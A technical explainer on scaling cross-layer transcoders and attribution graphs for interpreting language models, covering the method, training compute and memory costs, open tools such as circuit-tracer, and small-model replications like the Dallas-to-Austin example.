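# Scaling cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs to frontier-size language models

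## What cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs are

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a separate neural network that researchers train to imitate part of a language model, using units that a person can often interpret. Researchers can use a CLT to draw an attribution graph of the model's computation on a single prompt. The graph is a diagram that shows which units were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the model's answer. This technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain neural networks by analyzing their internals.

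In March 2025 Anthropic showed that the method works on a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers outside Anthropic can rarely afford to repeat this on any but small models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* as the largest study of this kind on open models. It covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and used a related tool that needs less compute than the CLT.

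The example throughout is a prompt that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku continued with "Austin". A model could reach this answer in two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin), or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the model.

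### The residual stream, MLP layers and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind these language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $t$ as two additions:

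$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{pre}^{(l,t)};\, x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

$x_{pre}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and $x_{mid}$ is the stream halfway through the layer. The attention heads, indexed by $h$, bring in information from earlier positions, which is how information about "Dallas" reaches the final word "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using simple units called neurons.

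Individual neurons are usually hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The remedy is to train a second, much wider network whose units, called features, nearly all stay at zero on any given token. With enough features and so few active at once, many of them match a concept people can name, such as Texas.

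### From one layer to many

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) does this for a single MLP. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $z$ holds the features' activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The encoder $W_{enc}$ determines how active each feature is, the decoder $W_{dec}$ turns those activations into a contribution to the output, and $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constant offsets. Training penalises both the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs and the total activation.

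Leaving attention aside, an early feature's contribution to a later one equals the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so only the activation varies with the prompt. This makes a computation easier to trace through features than through the original neurons, where one would have to follow the influence through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

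Using a separate transcoder at every layer produces duplicate features, though, because a computed result tends to stay in the residual stream for many layers and each layer's dictionary has to learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two concepts combine into a third over five layers. Separate dictionaries need 13 features to describe this, and most of the arrows between them show only that a concept is still present. Three features would be enough if each could write to several layers. The paper also sketched the CLT and warned that its simpler causal account probably differs from the one in the underlying model.

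Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the idea out into a full method. A CLT has as many layers as the model has MLPs. A feature at layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream there and nowhere else:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is that layer's encoder matrix and $a^{\ell}$ is the vector of feature activations. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it clears a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then draws on the features of that layer and of all earlier ones:

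$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ the decoder that carries features from layer $\ell'$ to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature therefore owns a separate decoder vector for every layer from its own to the last, and this is what makes CLTs expensive to train.

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

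$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of that feature's decoder vectors. The experimenter sets $\lambda$ and $c$. Since tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, a clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strongly it fires, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The decoder length is inside the tanh because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

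### The replacement model

The replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for all the MLP outputs and leaves attention as it is. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, it had the same top next token as the original model on 50% of their test prompts.

The 50% figure depends on how they chose the prompts. They took random short passages from the Pile, an open text collection, with the books removed, and kept only those where the model's own prediction was correct but less than 80% confident. The confidence limit was meant to exclude "boring" tokens, on which a replacement would presumably agree more often. So the figure is not an agreement rate for ordinary text, and it is for the research model, not Haiku. The test is also harsh because the CLT is trained only on clean activations from the original model, whereas in the replacement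 model each layer's input already contains errors from earlier reconstructions, and these errors compound.

### Tying the replacement to one prompt

A stand-in that agrees with Haiku only half the time is not good enough to explain why Haiku said "Austin". The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is specific to a single prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt. Then, at every layer and position, they add an error term, a constant equal to the gap between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws on earlier positions) and the normalization denominators (the numbers the model divides the stream by to control its scale) at their values from that run.

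The local replacement model now exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

Attention patterns and normalization denominators normally change with the residual stream, so one feature's effect on another depends on the rest of the computation. Freezing them makes the path between two features linear, because it then consists only of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold. A feature's preactivation, meaning its value before JumpReLU, is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation, and one can calculate how much each part contributed.

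As a result, the method can show what information moved between positions, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention went to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

### The attribution graph

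An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computes its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features (one node for each position where a feature is active), the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and they represent influences on the result that the CLT does not explain. On one jailbreak attempt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

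An edge is a direct linear effect. From a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ its weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

This is the pairwise rule for PLTs with two additions. First, it sums over all the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads, from the source's layer $\ell_s$ up to the target's layer $\ell_t$. Second, the Jacobian $J_{\ell \to t}$ (abbreviated notation) sums over every path from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer, whether directly along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads.

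Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $M$. The total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. They rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it, then keep the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary; they picked them by hand to get graphs that a person can read.

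Reading the graph is still manual work. A researcher looks at the texts on which each feature is most active, labels the feature, and groups features with the same role into a "supernode". For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming some capital. This group and the Texas group both feed a "say Austin" group, which makes the output "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas that skips Texas. Both of the explanations from the start were therefore partly right, because Haiku takes the two steps and also uses what looks like a memorised association.

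All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This change of answer is the best evidence here, because some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how the experimenters apply the intervention, but nothing forces the model to name the capital of the substituted state. In an August 2025 report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same route through Texas, again alongside shortcuts, in Gemma-2-2B,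 an open model with about two billion parameters.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of node inputs that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter, and is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from input tokens through features, rather than from error nodes.

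Suppose a token influences an output through a chain of two features, and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of the three links. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths with no error node at any link. Real graphs show a similar gap. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Pruning lowers both scores because pruned nodes count as errors. The graph for one acronym prompt kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 for completeness at the default threshold, compared with 236 nodes and 0.87 at a looser one.

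Neither score shows whether the replacement computes things the way the original does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the research model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged considerably over further layers. Short chains of features in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

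### The scale of the original work

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on both models, the smallest with 300,000 features. The results of their largest runs are below, where L0 is the average number of features active per token.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
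| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |

Haiku's CLT had three times the features and about five times the training data, but it still left nearly twice the error while using more features per token. Comparing error rates across two different models is rough, but one would expect a higher error if a more capable model has more to capture. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs of Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies come from those successful prompts.

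"Frontier-size" is a loose description of Haiku because it refers to a class of model, and Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's parameter count. Anthropic released the model in October 2024. The August 2025 report calls it a "then-frontier" model, while Anthropic's own paper calls it the company's "lightweight production model". Both descriptions are fair, since Haiku was a commercial model from a leading laboratory and was built to be light.

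## What it costs to train a cross-layer transcoder

Most of the cost of a CLT comes from its decoders, since each feature has one encoder vector but a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Let $F$ be the total number of features, $d$ the width of the residual stream (how many numbers the vector contains) and $L$ the number of layers. The encoders then have $F d$ weights. A feature in the first layer writes to all $L$ layers and a feature in the last layer writes to one, so if the layers have equal numbers of features, the average feature has $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors. Ignoring the small constant offsets, the total number of weights is

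$$P = F d + F d\,\frac{L+1}{2} \;\approx\; F d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)$$

A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, has 12 encoder matrices and 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 decoder matrices. The software package *decode clt* gives the same count.

With $F$ fixed, the total grows only in proportion to depth. But researchers usually want more features for a deeper model. If they keep $n$ features in each layer, then $F = nL$ and the decoders have about $n d L^2/2$ weights, which is quadratic in depth. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, also lets the number of features per layer grow with the width, which makes the number of weights quadratic in width too. A set of PLTs with the same number of features has $2Fd$ weights, so on a 26-layer model the CLT is about seven times as large.

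### From weights to GPU hours

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that use the weight in the forward pass, and the other four are for working out the gradients. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for language models, calls this the standard approximation. It carries over to a CLT as long as the software multiplies the full matrices, including all the zeros. For $T$ training tokens, the number of operations is

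$$C \approx 6\,P\,T$$

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two open Google models, and the formula comes within 3% of both estimates. An H100, a widely used AI GPU, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The hours in the table assume half that speed.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 26 and 2,304 | 42 and 3,584 |
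| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT weights, from the formula | 65 billion | 394 billion |
| Operations, from the formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| Operations, Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100 hours, Anthropic's estimate | 210 | 3,844 |

Training the CLT for the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute as training the one for the 2B model. Most of the increase comes from choosing to give the CLT more features and train it on more tokens, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The model's greater width and depth account for a factor of about 2.4.

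A well-funded academic group could manage either total. As a rough comparison with simpler tools, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 140 hours on H200s, which are H100s with more memory, for training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B. Besides GPU hours, training a CLT requires enough memory to hold it and fast enough data exchange between GPUs to keep them busy.

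### Memory

During training, the GPUs hold the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the gradient squared. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in August 2025 that 16-bit weights worked well, but that training was generally unstable unless Adam's averages stayed in 32 bits. They also needed stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that very small updates are not always lost. With these settings, each weight takes two bytes and its two averages take eight bytes in total.

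At ten bytes per weight, the Gemma 2 2B transcoder takes up about 645 GB, more than the 640 GB on a standard server with eight H100s. Training also needs room for gradients and intermediate results. The Gemma 2 9B transcoder takes up 3.9 TB, or the full memory of 50 H100s.

Adam's averages take up four fifths of this memory, so they are the obvious place to save. Lindsey and colleagues could in some cases store them in 8 bits, which reduces the total to four bytes per weight. They also had some success dropping the momentum, which on its own reduces the total to six bytes, but were still evaluating this. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later trained their transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* with momentum set to zero, so it seems to be unnecessary. These savings only shrink the memory by a constant factor, so a model twice as deep with the same number of features per layer still needs about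 four times as much.

### Splitting a CLT across GPUs

The simplest way to use several GPUs is data parallelism, where each GPU has a full copy of the network and works on different tokens. This fails once a copy is too big for one GPU. Ameisen and colleagues used feature sharding instead, which gives each GPU some of the features, with their encoders and all their decoders. Every GPU receives the same tokens and computes what its own features contribute to each layer's MLP output. An all-reduce then adds up these contributions across the GPUs and gives each GPU the total, which is the full reconstruction. Each GPU then updates its own weights.

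Fully sharded data parallelism, a general-purpose alternative, also splits up the weights but gathers them again whenever a GPU needs them. For a CLT, this moves far more data than exchanging reconstructions. A CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer has about 39 GB of 16-bit weights, while the reconstructions for a batch of 8,192 tokens take up about 0.5 GB.

Feature sharding still requires a lot of network traffic. A GPU that stores a fixed number of weights does the same amount of arithmetic per token whether those weights belong to a PLT or a CLT. But the GPUs have to add up $L d$ numbers per token for a CLT, because its features write to many layers, compared with $d$ for a PLT, whose features help reconstruct only one layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore put the network traffic at $L$ times that of PLTs. The links within one server are fast enough for this, but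 Lindsey and colleagues warn that larger CLTs soon outgrow a server, and that slow links between machines can then severely reduce training speed.

One remedy is to divide the decoders by output dimension, so that each GPU stores a slice of every feature's decoder vectors, for example 256 of the 2,048 coordinates. Given a list of the active features and their strengths, each GPU can compute its slice of the reconstruction, and the error on that slice, without an all-reduce. The GPUs exchange only this list and, later, a similar list of gradients. For Llama 3.2 1B, a list of 100 active features takes about 0.6 KB per token, compared with about 65 KB for a full reconstruction.

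This only helps if the list is short, and early in training it may not be. A TopK activation function keeps the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the length in advance. Ameisen and colleagues proposed dividing the decoders this way but did not implement it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, implemented it, and in its benchmark the GPUs ran at 47.8% of their theoretical speed, compared with 40% for feature sharding. The gain is modest, but the benchmark used four GPUs in one machine, where the network matters least.

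### Sparse kernels

Only a few hundred features out of millions are active, so almost all the decoder arithmetic is multiplication by zero, which GPU code called a sparse kernel can skip. The encoders still have to run in full on the forward pass, because finding the active features requires computing all of them. Sparse kernels therefore save the most when decoders account for most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that they could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to $L/2$, where $L$ is the number of layers, but had not implemented this either. McDougall and colleagues did use sparse kernels, and report that their effective operation count grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square.

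Lindsey and colleagues timed several implementations on about a million tokens, with 524,288 features, 128 of them active per token, and a width of 2,048.

| Implementation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse, COO format | 8.35 s | not given |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 s | not given |
| PyTorch sparse, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| OpenAI kernel | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
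| Meta xformers kernel | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

CSR is the recommended format for most purposes. It is nearly as fast as the best kernel and allows the number of active features to vary from token to token.

In this test only one feature in 4,096 is active, so the sparse version needs 4,096 times fewer operations than the dense one. The speedup is much smaller because a sparse kernel spends its time fetching decoder vectors from memory. A dense multiplication can fetch a vector once and use it for many tokens, but a sparse one has to fetch it again for each token that uses it. The OpenAI and Meta kernels already reach about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, so better code will not help much.

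Draye and colleagues found that with 65,536 features per layer, their sparse decoder was faster than dense arithmetic only below about 100 active features. With 16,384 features per layer, the threshold was about 20. Their library starts with dense arithmetic and switches to the sparse decoder when the number of active features falls below the threshold.

JumpReLU's threshold has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximation that also sends gradients to some inactive features. A sparse backward pass would leave out those gradients. Ameisen and colleagues thought the omission might not matter but had not tested it.

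### Storing the activations

A CLT is trained on the inputs and outputs of every MLP in the model. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so at two bytes per number, each token produces 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 131 KB. A billion tokens produce 131 TB, consistent with the figure of over 130 TB from Lindsey and colleagues. They add that storing this much data in the cloud ties a group to GPUs in the same cloud, because of the fees for moving the data out.

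One reason to store everything is to shuffle it. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so researchers usually mix tokens from many documents into each batch. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling. Lindsey and colleagues found that not shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on the final CLT, and they suggest that large batches may make shuffling less important.

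As a compromise, a rolling buffer holds activations for a million or more tokens (about 131 GB for this model), supplies batches from a random mixture of them, and refills as they run out. It mixes only the tokens it holds at one time, and every new training run has to run the language model again. For a CLT of this size on Llama 3.2 1B, rerunning the model adds only about 2% to the arithmetic of dense training, because a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. Draye and colleagues nonetheless found that reading stored activations was faster once they had reused them several times, as when trying many training settings.

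Their library also compresses the cache by storing each number in 8 bits (int8), with one scale factor per layer, and applying ordinary file compression. They report that this shrinks the cache by up to 3.6 times, and that a cache for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B went from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. These figures aren't quite consistent, since going from 20 to 4 is a factor of five, and at 131 KB per token the uncompressed cache would be 39 TB. The 8-bit storage also introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error. This could matter, since the finished CLT leaves about a quarter of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, though the two percentages may not measure error in the same way.

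### A training run on Llama 3.2 1B

Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge in March 2026 and described a full training run that can be used to check the formula. They trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers, using about 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s.

The formula gives this CLT about 19 billion weights and a training requirement of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The paper's figure of 27.4 billion weights is for a CLT with 50% more features. At 50% efficiency, eight H100s would finish training in about 2.4 hours. The actual run took seven times as long, so the GPUs did useful arithmetic at about 7% of their peak speed.

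The 50% utilization assumption is optimistic, but it explains little of this gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38–43% utilization for training Llama 3.1 405B, and at that rate the CLT would still take only about three hours. The network is also an unlikely cause, since all eight GPUs were in one server and had to sum only about half a gigabyte of reconstructions per batch. If the run used sparse decoding, it should have been faster than the formula predicts.

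Small batches are a more plausible cause. In the library's instructions, Draye and colleagues give a micro-batch size of 1,024 for this model and hardware, which would mean processing each batch of 8,192 tokens in eight pieces. Lindsey and colleagues warn that overly small micro-batches leave GPUs underused. Loading the data could be another bottleneck. To finish in 2.4 hours, the server would have to unpack about 4.5 GB of activations every second, or eight times that if each GPU's process unpacks the cache separately. Both explanations are guesses, because the paper gives no breakdown of the time. Whatever the cause, estimates that assume 50% efficiency, including Anthropic's for Gemma 2, are better read as targets for well-tuned code than as a basis for planning.

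### Extrapolating to 405 billion parameters

The figures below for the cost of a CLT on a model many times larger are extrapolated from the formulas above, not taken from a published estimate. They are based on the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model from 2024, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token. The calculation assumes 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, as in the largest Haiku run, with the features divided equally among the layers, dense arithmetic at 50% efficiency and ten bytes of memory per weight.

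| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| CLT weights | 31 trillion |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 hours | 1.7 million |
| Memory for weights and Adam's averages | 315 TB |
| Stored activations, 16-bit | 130 PB |

The CLT would have nearly 80 times as many weights as the model it explains. Training it would take only about 8% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta used to train the model, because it would train on far fewer tokens. At the 7% efficiency of the CLT-Forge run, the training time would rise from 1.7 million hours to about 12 million.

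Storing 130 PB of activations is the easiest of these requirements to avoid. Running the model again whenever training needs activations would add less than half a percent to the compute for dense training. Storage on this scale does have a precedent, since the suite of tools announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about 110 PB.

Ideal sparse kernels would cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to 63, to about 27,000 H100 hours, but they would not reduce the memory. The weights and Adam's averages alone would fill more than 3,900 H100s, about a quarter of the number Meta used to train the model. Spread over that many GPUs, the arithmetic would take about seven hours, and the network would be the bottleneck. With feature sharding, summing the reconstructions over 400-gigabit links would take between four days and a month, depending on how much of the summing happens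 inside each server first. A CLT of this size would therefore need to divide its decoders by output dimension as well.

The weakest assumption is the number of features, because nobody knows how many a model of this size needs. Thirty million is about 15 per layer for each unit of width, while the CLT-Forge run used 32. Matching that would take 66 million features and more than double the compute. Even that could be too few, since 30 million features left a reconstruction error of 21.7% on Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so the number of operations grows nearly as the square of the feature count. By that rule, a CLT with 300 million features would need close to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about eight times what it took to train the model.

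## Open tools for attribution graphs and the models they have reached

Researchers can draw attribution graphs on a single GPU using transcoders that others have trained and published. The main open tool for this is circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship program, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. Decode Research built a web interface for it on Neuronpedia, its interpretability website, where people can make graphs without writing code and had made more than 7,000 by August 2025.

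EleutherAI released a separate open library, Attribute, which supports CLTs, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own implementation for internal use.

### How circuit-tracer computes a graph

The program first runs the language model on the prompt and uses the transcoders to find the active features and error terms at each position. It also chooses which output tokens to explain. By default it takes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

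The program next computes the edges. The edge formula in the first section contains the product $J_{\ell \to t} W_{enc,t}$, which covers every path from layer $\ell$ to the target feature $t$. One backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, gives this product for all earlier layers and positions. During the pass, the program holds attention, normalization and the MLP outputs constant so that only direct effects count. It then combines the result with each earlier feature's activation and decoder vectors to get all the edges into that target.

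Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast attribution graphs with an older method that switches off active features one at a time and reruns the model for each. Faster approximations gave less accurate edges. The edges in an attribution graph are exact, but only for the local replacement model.

The program handles 256 targets per batch by default, starting with the output tokens and then moving to the features. It then prunes the graph with the method and default thresholds of Ameisen and colleagues. The user interprets the graph by hand and can run interventions with the same program.

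### Long prompts and large transcoders

The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Each feature is a target that needs its own backward pass, and each pass takes longer on a longer prompt, so the total work grows at least as fast as the square of the length. The table of edges also grows with the square, because it has a row for every target and a column for every source.

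Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku had 235 active features per token. At that density, a 100-token prompt has 23,500 active features and needs 92 batches and a table of about 2 GB. A 1,000-token prompt has 235,000 active features and needs 918 batches, each about ten times as long, and a table of about 220 GB.

A partial graph avoids most of this. The user sets a maximum number of features, and the program works backward from the output, picking those that seem to influence it most. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the standard index of Python software, gives a default limit of 7,500. For the 1,000-token prompt, this cuts the work to about 30 batches and the table to about 7 GB. However, the graph could leave out many weak features that matter together. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

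Storing the transcoders is also difficult. The largest open CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features, and its decoders take up about 156 GB at 16-bit precision. Very few of the decoder vectors are necessary for one prompt, because inactive features contribute nothing. circuit-tracer therefore keeps the decoders on disk and loads only the vectors of active features (lazy loading). The vectors for ten thousand active features take up about 0.6 GB. The encoders have to run in full, but the program can delay loading them until they are used.

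Running circuit-tracer takes about as much GPU memory as running the language model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB for Gemma 2 2B, which a free Google Colab session provides, and up to 40 GB for larger models. They give no run times, but note that more memory makes attribution faster.

### Which models have open transcoders

At first, circuit-tracer relied on TransformerLens, a library that supports only certain model architectures. In January 2026 it added a second backend, NNsight. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that NNsight works with any model in the widely used Transformers library once the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. NNsight is slower and uses more memory than TransformerLens.

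Software support is therefore no longer the main limit, but someone still has to train a transcoder for every MLP layer in a model. The table shows what is openly available.

| Model family | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B (426,000 or 2.5 million features) |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |
| Llama 3 | 1B and 8B | 1B (524,000 features) |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | sizes including 0.6B |
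| GPT-OSS | none listed | 20B (listed without results) |

The Qwen3 CLTs come from BluelightAI, a company that uses them with circuit-tracer. The last row, a CLT for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, is doubtful. PyPI lists it, but the listing includes no evaluation, and the 2025 version of Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page offers only sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features but don't imitate its MLPs. GPT-OSS 20B would be by far the largest model with an open CLT. Without that entry, the largest has about two billion parameters.

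Decode Research's *Releases* page also records a bug in how the program computed error nodes for skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. Until version 0.3.1, in January 2026, the program left out this path, which made the error nodes too large. Graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with skip transcoders before the fix therefore understate how much the transcoders explain. The latest version on the page is 0.5.0, from April 2026.

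### Replications on small models

The smallest replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, tested whether a CLT would recover a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. It used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model tends to complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behavior to neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

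Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. It had 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. The graph led to features that help with the task, but their roles differ from those of the neurons. One promotes large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another responds only when the starting year ends in a number from 6 to 14, and promotes endings between about 10 and 30. Other features promote even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help in finding a later year.

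Lindsey and colleagues think training for sparsity probably produces the narrow features. They describe a similar problem with addition. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs show something closer to a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. A transcoder can therefore predict an MLP's output well and still give a misleading picture of how the model represents numbers.

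In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark the ends of clauses and the subjects of sentences. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Changing these features changes how the model continues the sentence.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the 2.5-million-feature CLT. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their values on a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Interventions this strong show that the features can control the answer, but are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

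They also tried a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, this time with PLTs. When they set the Spanish-language features to −2 times their normal values, the model continued in English, still about basketball.

### Per-layer transcoders on larger models

Published work on models above two billion parameters uses per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3 4B, and the planning study by Hanna and Ameisen covered models with up to 14 billion parameters.

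In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used graphs to detect mistakes. They trained PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step. For each step, they computed a graph with circuit-tracer's code and summarized it with statistics such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

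The table gives the chance that each method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% |
| Boolean logic | 76% | 59% |
| GSM8K (school math word problems) | 70% | 63% |

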